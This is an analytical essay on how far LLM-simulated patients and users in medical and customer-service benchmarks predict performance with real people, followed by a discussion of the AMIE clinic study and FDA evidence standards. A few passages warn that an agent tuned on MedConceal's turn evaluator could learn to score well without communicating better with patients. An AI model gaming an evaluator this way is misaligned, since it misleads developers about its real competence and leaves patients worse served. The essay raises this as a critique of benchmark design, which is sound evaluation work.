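Human and AI clinicians in MedConceal saw the same simulated patients, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how either would do with real patients. Han and colleagues did not have trained actors play the same cases, so the simulated patients can't be compared with people in the same roles.

Three properties of simulated patients are easy to confuse. Realism means the conversation seems convincing to a reader. Fidelity means the simulator withholds, forgets and discloses information much as patients do. Predictive value means scores with the simulator predict scores with people.

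A simulated version of the bus driver with the irregular heartbeat might sound realistic when he grumbles about his shifts but have poor fidelity because he admits his fear of bleeding as soon as anyone is kind to him. A simulator could also match the average patient well but predict badly if it reacts wrongly to the habits that distinguish one clinician from another.

### What realism ratings measure

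Clinicians helped Han and colleagues review MedConceal's simulator before the study. Replies had to be short, raise only one or two issues at a time, and use words that suited the patient's background. Simulated patients had to reveal their concerns gradually and, in the intervention task, push back realistically before accepting a plan. These requirements are sensible, but they reflect what experts find plausible. The later audit checked the simulator's recorded states against the transcript and did not compare them with what a real patient would have done.

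KlinikeBench shows that high ratings from clinicians are weak evidence that simulated patients behave like real ones. Fang and colleagues asked 30 clinicians to rate 50 unlabelled conversations, 35 with simulated patients and 15 reference conversations, from 1 to 5, where 5 meant indistinguishable from a real patient. The simulated patients scored higher than those in the reference conversations on human-likeness (3.76 against 3.45), emotional appropriateness (3.50 against 3.31) and how gradually they disclosed their history (3.69 against 3.43).

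Fang and colleagues conclude that their patient profiles produce realistic conversations. But simulated conversations cannot be more realistic than real ones, so raters who scored them higher must have been judging something else, perhaps clarity or completeness. The reference conversations may also have been a poor standard, because Fang and colleagues describe them as real conversations adapted from patient records, which suggests that they were not word-for-word recordings.

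*VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, also raises the problem that clinicians may compare a chat with the therapy sessions they know, even though people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

Realism ratings can also miss serious errors. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that checks the patient's statements against the medical record before the AI doctor receives them. The simulator invented symptoms at a rate of 6.7% with the check and 24.2% without it. Yet the two versions received similar realism ratings, 4.05 out of 5 with the check and 4.18 without it.

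### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough medical test of predictive value. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each person up to two of ten medical scenarios, written in the second person, to treat as their own. One described a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

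The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full scenarios without a human user. Later they replaced the participants with simulated users, played by GPT-4o. Its prompt contained the scenario, the two questions, and instructions to use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. GPT-4o then talked to one of the three models until it was ready to answer the questions. They ran each scenario ten times with each model, for 300 conversations in total.

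| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users helped by the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People helped by the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

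Simulated users chose the right action about as often as the models did alone, but real users chose it at least 12 percentage points less often than the models alone.

The researchers closely read transcripts of 30 of the human conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the participant never added any symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. A simulated patient that reads and remembers everything would not reproduce this gap. The gap also matters for MedConceal's intervention task, where a good explanation counts whether or not a real patient would have taken it in.

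Bean and colleagues then tested whether the scenarios that went well with simulated users also went well with people, fitting a line for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario scoring ten points higher in simulation also scored ten points higher with people. The slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the choice of action. For naming conditions they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so higher simulated scores did not predict higher scores with people.

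The result for actions may be a little better than it looks. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, simulated users were either always right or always wrong. These extreme scores flatten the slope even if the scenarios come out in roughly the right order. Each slope is also based on only ten scenarios, but a slope of 1 is still well outside the margin of error in all six cases.

The study is limited as evidence about hidden concerns. Participants used the three models between August and October 2024, so the models were old when the paper came out in February 2026. Newer models may ask better questions, and newer simulators may behave differently. Participants were acting out a scenario they had just read. They felt no pain or fear, and when a model asked about something the text didn't cover, they had no experience to draw on. The simulator was also basic and had no disclosure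 gate, so the study shows that a plausible simulated user can give badly misleading scores, but it doesn't test a simulator like MedConceal's.

It also provides little evidence of whether simulations can rank models correctly, because the three models gave fairly similar results with people.

### Simulated customers are easier to serve

Other comparisons of simulated and human users come from customer service. τ-bench is a test in which an AI agent handles flight bookings or shop orders for a customer played by an LLM. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

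The simulated customers were more cooperative than people. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for human customers, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for humans. Simulators tended to give the name, email address and order number at the start, while a person might just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, simulators politely tried another approach, while people were more likely to complain. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions, not to greater realism.

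More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people, except among OpenAI's models. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt that the researchers based on their findings made some features of the simulated customer's behavior more human, but the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The trial was small, but it is the most direct evidence that making a simulator sound more human can make its scores less accurate.

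Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured the same kind of gap for different groups of people. They chose 18 τ-bench shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, defined by how often the agent, GPT-4o, had succeeded with a simulated customer: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did the tasks with the same agent. The calibration error is

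ECE = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|,

where *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level.

For US speakers of Standard American English, the agent's average success rate was 50.6%, close to the simulated average, which is 50% by design because it averages the six levels. The calibration error was still 11.7 points, because some tasks were too hard with the simulator and others too easy. Across all US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and in 39.0% of attempts at tasks where it had succeeded with it 60% of the time.

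Some of this error comes from the study design. An agent that fails a task five times in a row has partly been unlucky and will probably do better next time, even with the same simulator. Luck is a less likely explanation at the 60% level, and it can't explain the differences between groups of people who did the same tasks. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, success was 39.4% and the calibration error was 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates for the two dialects were 52.1% and 33.4%, so a single simulated score can't be right for both groups.

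The simulated and human conversations had similar numbers of turns and words per turn, so a reader would have had trouble spotting the problem. They failed for different reasons, though. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. A developer who worked only from the simulated failures would spend too little time on misunderstandings with customers.

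Both papers acknowledge that these results may not carry over to medicine. Customers normally want the agent to know their problem, but patients with a hidden concern may not. An overly forthcoming simulator could therefore distort the results more in a test like MedConceal.

### Simulated patients compared with human ones

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients with real people in conversations about depression. It tested seven models in each of two simulator designs, including Patient-ψ, whose patient shared too much in the PATIENTACT comparison. The human patients wrote 18 words per message on average, while the simulated ones averaged between 64 and 319. More than 40% of the human patients did not move past describing their problem in the first 16 turns. Most simulated patients had moved on by about the third turn, and their mood soon became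 more positive. The simulated patients also differed less from one another than the people did.

Patients who cheer up this quickly would make almost any clinician look effective in a test of intervention. Larger models did not reliably behave more like people, and the design of the simulator often mattered more than the model. When 20 mental health professionals chose which of two simulated conversations seemed more like one with a real patient, their majority choice agreed with the PSI-Bench ranking in 92% of comparisons. So experts can sometimes tell which simulated patient is more realistic, at least when they compare two conversations side by side and the difference is fairly large.

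The human conversations are weaker evidence than they seem, because actors and crowd workers produced them. The simulated patients talked to an AI counselor, which may have rushed them, although the results were similar with a second AI counselor.

In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the clinician's lines from 21 interviews in which people had played patients with respiratory complaints, so the models and the human actors responded to the same lines. The models used fewer words like "um" and "well" than the actors and expressed more fear, disgust and sadness. No model was the most humanlike on every measure.

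Every model's replies also stayed closer in meaning to the clinician's last question than the human replies did. This may be the most important difference for hidden concerns. James's remark about losing his job was a useful clue because it strayed from asthma. A patient who sticks closely to each question will give fewer such clues.

Patients can also be hard to understand when they aren't trying to hide anything. VeriSim makes simulated patients forget dates, ramble, panic, use vague words or deny something embarrassing until the doctor asks with empathy. Mansouri and colleagues gave 300 patients two such difficulties each and had seven AI doctors diagnose them. Accuracy was 15 to 25 percentage points lower than with clear, forthcoming versions of the same patients, with the best model falling from 84.5% to 69.2%, and conversations were 34% to 55% longer. Scores can therefore depend heavily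 on the type of patient in the test. The drop in a real clinic could be different, because the researchers chose the difficulties and their severity, and nobody has measured whether real patients have them in the same mixture.

Basing simulated patients on real conversations should make them more realistic, but differences remain. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tested medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, built its simulated patients this way and had local teams check the results. Conversations with real users were still longer and more varied than the simulated ones.

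### Students with an AI patient and a human one

*Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient vs a Human Standardized Patient* (Yanagita and Uehara, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 48 medical students in Japan. Each student interviewed a patient with depression and one with appendicitis, once with GPT-4o playing the patient by text and once with a physician in the role. Half the students started with the AI, and at least three days separated the two rounds. Two specialists scored the interviews.

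The students averaged 22.7 with the AI patient and 23.9 with the human one, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. They reported almost the same rapport with both (5.3 and 5.4 on a seven-point scale) and similar satisfaction, so their ratings of the encounters did not reflect the difference in their performance. The medium may explain much of the gap, since students could see and hear the physician but not the AI patient.

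A gap in the averages would matter little if the same students did well both times. The published statistics allow a rough check. The mean difference was 1.24 and the paired *t* statistic was 3.7, so the standard deviation of the students' individual differences was 1.24 × √48 / 3.7, or about 2.32. Both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 1.7. If *r* is the correlation between a student's two scores, then

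2.32² = 1.7² + 1.7² − 2*r* × 1.7²,

which gives *r* ≈ 0.07. A student's score with the AI patient was almost no help in predicting the same student's score with the human one.

With 48 students, the true correlation could be as high as 0.35. The students were at the same stage of training, which leaves less variation to predict, and some may have improved when they met the same cases again. A wider range of clinicians might give a much stronger correlation. But this is one of the few trials in which the same people interviewed both kinds of patient, and it found no evidence that interviews with the AI patient could identify the better interviewers.

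### Which way the error runs for hidden concerns

Without a gate on disclosure, a simulated patient will probably reveal concerns too easily and make clinicians look better than they are. The direction of the bias is harder to predict for a simulator like MedConceal's.

In some respects the simulated patients are too easy. They never leave, and in the longer confirmation setting OpenBioLLM eventually drew out 94% of their concerns, a rate few doctors could expect with real patients. The source posts also came from people who were willing to discuss their problems in public.

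In other respects, MedConceal's patients may be harder to draw out than real ones. Some patients in the large VA project volunteered obstacles, but a MedConceal patient may keep every concern hidden until the doctor invites them to share their worries. The clinician also gets fewer hints to follow up if the LLM that writes the replies sticks closely to each question, as the models in the respiratory study did.

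The gate can also favor one communication style over another. Suppose the bus driver mentions his father, and the clinician writes only "Your father?" and waits. A real driver might well tell the whole story. But the turn evaluator would probably score those two words low on emotional responsiveness and partnership, and they share almost nothing with the written description of his fear of bleeding. A longer message that sympathizes, invites worries and mentions bleeding could score well on all three. A system trained on this simulator might therefore learn to write messages that score better without communicating any better with patients.

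MedConceal's human reveal rate of 0.558 therefore can't be converted into a rate for real consultations, and it isn't clear whether the real rate would be higher or lower.

### Can an artificial patient still rank clinicians?

Defenders of simulation can accept all this and reply that a benchmark doesn't need lifelike scores to make a fair comparison. If the simulated patients are equally artificial for everyone, the better clinician should still come out ahead. The argument is easy to write down. Let clinician *k*'s simulated score be

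*S*ₖ = *R*ₖ + *b* + *e*ₖ,

where *R*ₖ is the score the clinician would get with real patients, *b* is an error that affects everyone equally, and *e*ₖ is an error specific to that clinician. The difference between two clinicians is then

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (*R*₁ − *R*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂).

The shared error *b* has disappeared. If a simulator makes every clinician look 20 points better, it still ranks them correctly.

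Some evidence supports this defence. In VeriSim, the seven AI doctors ranked in the same order with clear patients as with confusing ones, although every score fell sharply with the confusing ones. When Fang and colleagues changed the model playing the patient in KlinikeBench, the ranking of eight AI clinicians stayed broadly similar, but GPT-6 Astra came first with one patient model and Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 tied for first with another. However, these tests compare one simulator with another, and two simulators can share the same bias. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each used a single agent in their main comparison with people, so their results can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly.

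The defence fails when *e*₁ and *e*₂ differ by more than the real gap between the clinicians. In MedConceal's confirmation task, the human clinicians' reveal rate was only 0.036 above Claude's at eight turns, so a bias of four percentage points in their favor would be enough to create that lead. Creating their 0.134 lead on intervention would take a much larger bias. If the turn evaluator favors long, polished replies, the bias is probably against the clinicians and their real advantage is larger. But GPT-5.2's results suggest that the evaluator may have underrated some AI systems, so the direction of the bias could vary between systems.

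The ranking also fails if the gate is so easy or so strict that skill makes no difference to the score.

People may also treat a machine differently from a doctor. Real patients usually know which one they are talking to, but MedConceal's gate responds to the words regardless of who wrote them. Patients who fear being judged might tell software more than a doctor, while others might trust it less. One of Bean's participants seems to have withheld information on purpose to check whether the conditions the model suggested were right. A simulator that reacts identically to AI agents and clinicians leaves out any such difference, which could be larger than the gaps the benchmark measures.

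Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare systems broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. For MedConceal, actors could learn a sample of the 300 profiles and type their replies in the same chat window, without knowing whether a clinician or an AI system was asking. A sample of thirty would be too small to confirm the clinicians' lead on intervention, but it could show whether the turns that open a concern in the simulator also persuade an actor to disclose it. Actors would still have to judge when a patient would speak, so a further check would need real patients who had told an interviewer their concerns beforehand, as the patients in Barry's study had.

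## Whether a good result shows readiness for patients

Suppose a developer releases a clinician agent that draws out and resolves as many hidden concerns as MedConceal's human clinicians did, in conversations of the same length, and announces that it is ready for patients. Han and colleagues make no such claim for any system. They describe MedConceal as a controlled evaluation that still needs clinical validation. The developer's inference is tempting, though, and it depends on five premises:

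1. The simulated patients stand in for real ones.
2. The score captures how well a clinician elicits and resolves concerns.
3. The human reference represents acceptable care.
4. Skill in text chat carries over to the clinic.
5. The test leaves nothing important out.

A system is clinically ready when evidence supports using it with real patients for a stated purpose under stated supervision. The developer's announcement mentions neither a purpose nor supervision. An agent might be ready to interview patients before an appointment, with a doctor reading the transcript, but far from ready to treat them without supervision.

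The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33% (0.8⁵). The agent could still be ready if one premise were false, but its score would no longer establish that.

### Do the simulated patients stand in for real ones?

In Bean's trial, scenarios that went well with simulated users often went badly with real people, which counts against this premise. A defender can reply that medical schools and licensing bodies already examine doctors using actors who play patients, and few people think those examinations are worthless.

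The evidence on whether such examinations predict how well doctors perform in practice is mixed. Rethans and colleagues (1991), in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, tested 36 Dutch general practitioners with standardized patients twice, once unannounced in their own practices and once in an examination. The doctors did better in the examination, and their total scores in the two settings were essentially unrelated (a correlation of −0.04). The correlation rose to 0.45 when the researchers took efficiency and the length of the consultation into account. With only 36 doctors, the true value of the first correlation could be as high as about 0.3.

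*Physician scores on a national clinical skills examination as predictors of complaints to medical regulatory authorities* (Tamblyn et al., 2007) is a much larger study. It followed 3,424 doctors who had taken Canada's clinical skills examination, which uses standardized patients. Doctors whose communication scores were two standard deviations lower had a 38% higher rate of complaints. The link between behavior with actors and complaints years later is real but modest, since two standard deviations separate an average candidate from one near the bottom, and most doctors attract no complaint in any one year.

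The two studies are compatible, because an examination can identify a group of doctors who will have more problems and still be a poor predictor of how a particular doctor will behave on a busy day.

Neither study's findings transfer easily to AI agents. A doctor who takes such an examination has already spent years with real patients under supervision, so the examination only has to add to what supervisors know. Doctors also use many of the same abilities with an actor as with a patient. An AI agent tuned on simulated patients may have learned habits that work only on them. The link between simulated and real performance therefore has to be shown separately for AI agents, and nobody has shown it for MedConceal.

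### Does the score capture eliciting and resolving?

MedConceal's two records of a conversation sometimes conflict. For example, GPT-5.2's findings matched many more concerns than the simulator recorded as revealed. Almost every AI system also "resolved" a concern on the first turn the rules allowed. An agent could therefore score as well as the human clinicians without doing what they did.

Han and colleagues define two further measures that would help. One is a stricter version of precision and recall, in which a finding counts only if the simulator recorded that concern as revealed. The other counts replies in which patients still worry, hesitate or ask to avoid the plan after the simulator has marked their concern as addressed. This second measure would distinguish satisfied patients from those whose concerns only met the scoring rules for being addressed. The paper gives no results for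 either measure, and the second cannot be calculated for the 20-turn intervention runs because they stop as soon as they succeed.

Large differences in the scores are probably real despite these faults. Even with 20 turns, OpenBioLLM resolved only about a tenth as many primary concerns as the human clinicians, and no plausible correction to the scoring would make the two equal. But the developer's argument is about an agent that matches clinicians, and showing that two sides are equal requires a much more accurate measure than showing that one is far ahead.

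### Does the human reference represent acceptable care?

The human clinicians left the primary concern unresolved in 172 of 300 cases. Of the 75 primary concerns rated high in severity, they resolved 34 and Doctor-R1, with 20 turns, resolved 35. An agent that matched the clinicians would therefore leave more than half of these concerns unresolved.

This objection can be taken too far. The human clinicians had only ten minutes with a patient they had never met, and the Weiner study showed that doctors in ordinary practice often do badly too. A new service can be worth having, even if it isn't excellent, when it is better than what its patients would otherwise get. Someone facing a three-week wait for an appointment may otherwise use a search engine, so that may be the right comparison. But a developer would have to test that comparison too, and the chatbots in Bean's trial did not do better.

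An agent can also match the clinicians' average score and still pose different risks. If one doctor never asks about money, only that doctor's patients suffer and a colleague may notice, but the same omission in a widely used agent affects every patient who uses it. Comparing the agent with 159 people who have different blind spots doesn't show how often a single blind spot can safely be repeated. To find out, a developer would have to examine which patients the agent fails and whether they have something in common.

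### Does skill in text chat carry over to the clinic?

A doctor in the room can see a patient look away when a test is mentioned. MedConceal does not score whether a clinician or agent notices such a sign or handles it well. An agent might be very good at getting patients to share their worries in writing but miss worries that show only in a patient's voice.

Developers are beginning to test agents in other media. In August 2026, Palepu announced a version of Google's AMIE that conducts video consultations, again in simulated settings (*AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, 2026). Such tests replace an assumption about the medium with evidence, but they don't show how the system does with real patients.

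The developer can also avoid the premise by proposing to use the agent only in text chat. Many patients already send their doctors messages, and an interview typed at home needs no bedside manner. This is a good reply, but it narrows the claim a good deal, and it shows why the claim has to state what the agent will be used for. Text chats with real patients can also differ from those in the test, because a real patient may type slowly, have a relative looking over their shoulder, or be unsure who will read the answers.

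### Does the test leave anything important out?

Safety is the most obvious omission. MedConceal doesn't fully assess whether advice is medically correct, follows guidelines or avoids dangerous combinations of treatments. In a small additional check, Han and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read 100 of Doctor-R1's intervention consultations and 100 of the human clinicians', and flag any that contained clearly harmful, contraindicated or medically inappropriate advice. It flagged one of Doctor-R1's and three of the clinicians'.

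They conclude that Doctor-R1 did not obviously achieve its successes by giving more unsafe advice, and the check can support little more than that. If the two sides were equally safe, a split of unsafe cases at least as uneven as one to three would still occur about 62% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe advice runs from almost zero to 5.4% for Doctor-R1 and from 0.6% to 8.5% for the clinicians. A study would need roughly 770 consultations on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 1% and 3%.

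More consultations would not fix the other problems. No clinician reviewed the flags, so nobody knows how many were wrong or how much harmful advice the judge missed. The judge was also told to flag only advice that the clinician stated, which excludes harm by omission. An agent would pass even if it never asked a man with chest pain whether the pain was spreading to his arm. It would also pass if it recommended a drug without asking what else the patient took, as long as nothing in the conversation revealed an interaction. Both sides already had a target plan, so the check is weak evidence of how safe their advice would be if they had to choose the treatment themselves.

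Clinicians in MedConceal can't physically examine the patient. In practice, an examination sometimes changes what a patient is willing to talk about. It can also reveal signs, such as bruises, that give a doctor reason to ask a question no chart would suggest.

In an emergency, an agent has to recognize the danger, say so at once, and address any fears while helping the patient get care. If a woman with sudden weakness on one side is afraid of hospitals, her fear matters a great deal, but she may miss the chance of treatment if the agent spends eight turns exploring it. MedConceal's gate rewards unhurried exploration, and its delay between a concern opening and becoming addressed may even reward the slower approach.

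The test also leaves out follow-up, because each conversation stands alone. A patient who agrees to take insulin may stop a few days later, and the clinician often learns why only at the next visit. Simulations can cover part of this. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of AMIE built for care over several visits. But simulated patients aren't actually taking a treatment that they could stop between visits.

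No single test has to cover everything. In principle, separate tests of diagnosis, drug safety and the handling of emergencies might together cover most of what matters, provided that they all use the same version of the agent with the same instructions. But separate tests can still miss problems that arise in combination, as with the woman who is both in danger and afraid. An agent may pass one test on reassurance and another on urgency, and still reassure a frightened patient who needs an ambulance.

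### Does a poor score show that an agent is unfit?

Several of the weaknesses above also make a poor result on MedConceal weaker evidence that an agent shouldn't be used with patients. GPT-5.2's low reveal rate may reflect how the turn evaluator scores its questions. An agent can lose credit for recommending a sensible alternative to the target plan. And a tool that only collects a list of medicines before an operation may do that job well without drawing out the patient's fears.

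The strength of the evidence from a test result depends on how often fit and unfit agents pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 candidate agents are fit for some use, and that 90% of the fit agents and 50% of the unfit ones pass. Then 18 fit and 40 unfit agents pass. Passing is weak evidence here, because it raises the chance that an agent is fit only from 20% to 31%. Failing is strong evidence, because only 2 of the 42 agents that fail are fit, or about 5%.

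If quirks of the simulator made 40% of the fit agents fail, an agent that passed would have a 23% chance of being fit, and one that failed would have a 17% chance. The chance before the test was 20%, so either result would be almost uninformative. Nobody has measured these rates for MedConceal, and doing so would require knowing independently which agents are fit.

A poor score is easier to investigate than a good one, because someone can read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. For example, a clinician can see where Doctor-R1 went wrong with the patient on the island without trusting the gate. If the transcripts show sensible questions that the evaluator scored badly, the fault lies with the test. After a good score, the reader would have to look for problems that neither the patient nor the simulator brought up.

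### AMIE with real patients

The most informative test so far of a conversational AI doctor with real patients ran between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, appeared in March 2026, and The Lancet published the study in October. Patients with an urgent care appointment typed their history to the AI, AMIE, up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms, suggested possible diagnoses to discuss and wrote a summary for their clinician.

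Of 114 patients who began, 100 finished the chat. Two of those 100 did not have their appointment, one because she was outside Massachusetts and the other because the symptoms had gone, so the analysis covers 98. The study had a single arm, with no comparison group that went straight to the appointment without using AMIE.

A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and could stop it for a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress, potentially harmful advice, or a request from the patient. No supervisor had to stop a conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* lists these as one invented statement and five conversations in which supervisors added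 clinical information. A doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious.

MedConceal can measure whether a clinician agent relieves a patient's fears but not whether it creates new ones, because each simulated patient's concerns are fixed in advance.

The absence of safety stops in 98 chats is encouraging, but the sample is small. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*, which is about 3% for 98 chats. Showing that stops would be needed in fewer than one chat in a thousand would take about 3,000 chats without one. The 3% figure also applies only to supervised chats with selected patients, who spoke to the supervising physician straight afterwards.

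The study enrolled only adults with a single main complaint, after clinic staff had ruled out emergencies. Patients also had to be registered with the practice, use its online portal, have English as their primary language and own a laptop or desktop computer. The study excluded pregnant patients and complaints about mental health. The people left out may be more likely than average to have a concern they find hard to raise.

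In two cases, it emerged during the chat that the patient really wanted to talk about something other than the reason for the visit listed on the chart. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The exclusion rules then removed both patients, so the results leave out what may be the nearest the study came to hidden concerns.

None of the study's stated outcomes counts concerns that patients kept to themselves. Physicians used the transcripts to rate how well AMIE sought, detected and tried to address patients' concerns, and they gave it the top score in all 98 cases. But a transcript can't show a worry that the patient never mentioned, so AMIE would probably get a perfect score if it dealt well with the concerns patients did mention, even if they withheld others.

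The patients gave lower ratings than the physicians on all four qualities that both groups scored, including empathy and the handling of patients' concerns. Only the patients knew what they had left out, which is a good reason to prefer their view on this question. That knowledge may not explain the gap, however, since patients and physicians often disagree about how a consultation went.

Fewer than half of the patients felt that the system would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, and these ratings were worse than those from actors in the earlier simulated studies. Patients also knew that a physician was watching and that their own clinician would receive the transcript. A real patient with an embarrassing problem therefore had several reasons to leave it out that a simulated patient doesn't have.

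AMIE did well on diagnosis, with the final diagnosis among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases. Blinded physicians rated its management plans about as appropriate and safe as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but less practical. They gave the clinicians' plans the top score for practicality in 91 cases and AMIE's in 73. For cost-effectiveness, the figures were 86 and 66. The comparison was unequal because AMIE had no access to medical records and could not examine patients. Still, the result is consistent with earlier studies in which a medically sound plan can be wrong for the patient who has to follow it.

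Google's headline, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), goes further than the study's design allows. The support for it comes largely from interviews in which some clinicians said that patients arrived better prepared and that rapport came more quickly. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how those visits would have gone without AMIE. Alphabet funded this study too. According to Hits Radio, the researchers conclude more cautiously that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

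MedConceal and the clinic study have nearly opposite strengths.

| | MedConceal | AMIE clinic study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Simulated | Real |
| Hidden concerns known in advance | Yes | No |
| Clinicians hold the same conversations for comparison | Yes | No |
| Choice of treatment tested | No, the plan is given | Yes, but patients never saw AMIE's plans |
| Live supervision | None needed | A physician watched every chat |
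| Later course followed | No | Eight weeks of medical records, to establish the diagnosis |

### A randomized study

A randomized trial would supply the comparison group. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced one with Included Health, an American provider of virtual care. The study would recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare conversational AI with standard clinical practice in online consultations. It had not started when it was announced and still needed approval from an ethics board. The announcement gives no sample size, main outcome or date for results.

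Random assignment would deal with the biggest weakness of the Boston study. If patients in the two groups differ only by chance at the start, a later difference in their health or satisfaction probably comes from the care they received. Recruiting nationwide should also bring in a wider range of people and conditions.

A trial with real patients would not automatically show anything about hidden concerns. If patients who use the AI end up just as healthy and satisfied as those who see clinicians, they might have disclosed more to it, disclosed less and been lucky, or had few concerns that mattered. To find out, the researchers could interview a random sample of patients in both groups before their consultations, as Barry and colleagues did, and check afterwards which worries had come up. The interviews might themselves prompt some patients to speak up, so the researchers would also need a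 second sample without interviews for comparison. This would add cost, but interviewing even a few hundred patients would provide better evidence about disclosure than testing any number of simulated ones.

### What the US regulator asks for

In the United States, a system's intended use largely determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only when it advises health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that gives diagnoses or treatment advice directly to patients doesn't qualify for that exemption. The FDA can still choose not to enforce its requirements for products it considers low-risk.

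The evidence the FDA requires depends on a device's risk and on whether a similar device is already sold. For many devices of moderate risk, a company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. New kinds of device and high-risk ones need reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Under federal regulations, this means that the probable benefits to health outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as intended, and that the device produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is for. Evidence of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled investigations, though the FDA can accept other valid scientific evidence.

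The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, adds recommendations specific to AI: companies should test performance on data that represent the intended patients, report results for relevant subgroups, show that people can use the product correctly, and explain how they will monitor it after release. The guidance is not binding, and neither it nor the regulations set a standard for drawing out hidden concerns.

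A MedConceal score could support a regulatory application, but it couldn't show clinically significant results in patients because the benchmark only uses simulated ones. The rules also have a gap that affects far more people than any application does. A company can offer a general-purpose chatbot without intending it as a medical device, even though millions of people will ask it about their health. For those systems, a public benchmark may be one of the few tests that people outside the company can run.

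Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners, told Hits Radio that the National Health Service needs similar evidence from larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care and check whether they improve patients' outcomes. She also pointed out that the Boston study can't show how safe AMIE would be without a doctor watching.

### What the benchmarks are good for now

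MedConceal's most useful contribution so far is probably its description of one failure, prescribing before probing. A developer can check any system for this failure within an afternoon, at no risk to patients, and rerun the same case after trying to fix it. The check is useful as long as a clinician who reads the transcript agrees that the agent did something wrong, even if the simulator isn't lifelike in every respect.

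Benchmarks are also useful for comparing two versions of the same agent. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers moved AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected only a minimal loss of performance. A change like this is worth testing on simulated patients, since a new model may ask different questions even if it is just as accurate on medical facts. Errors in the simulator are more likely to cancel out in this comparison because the two versions probably share many habits.

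Small changes in the score still mean little. With 300 cases and a success rate near 40%, two versions have to differ by about eight percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less if both tend to succeed on the same cases. Developers should run each version several times, keep the patient model and the turn evaluator fixed, and exclude some cases from tuning. Otherwise an agent can improve its score by learning what the evaluator scores highly.

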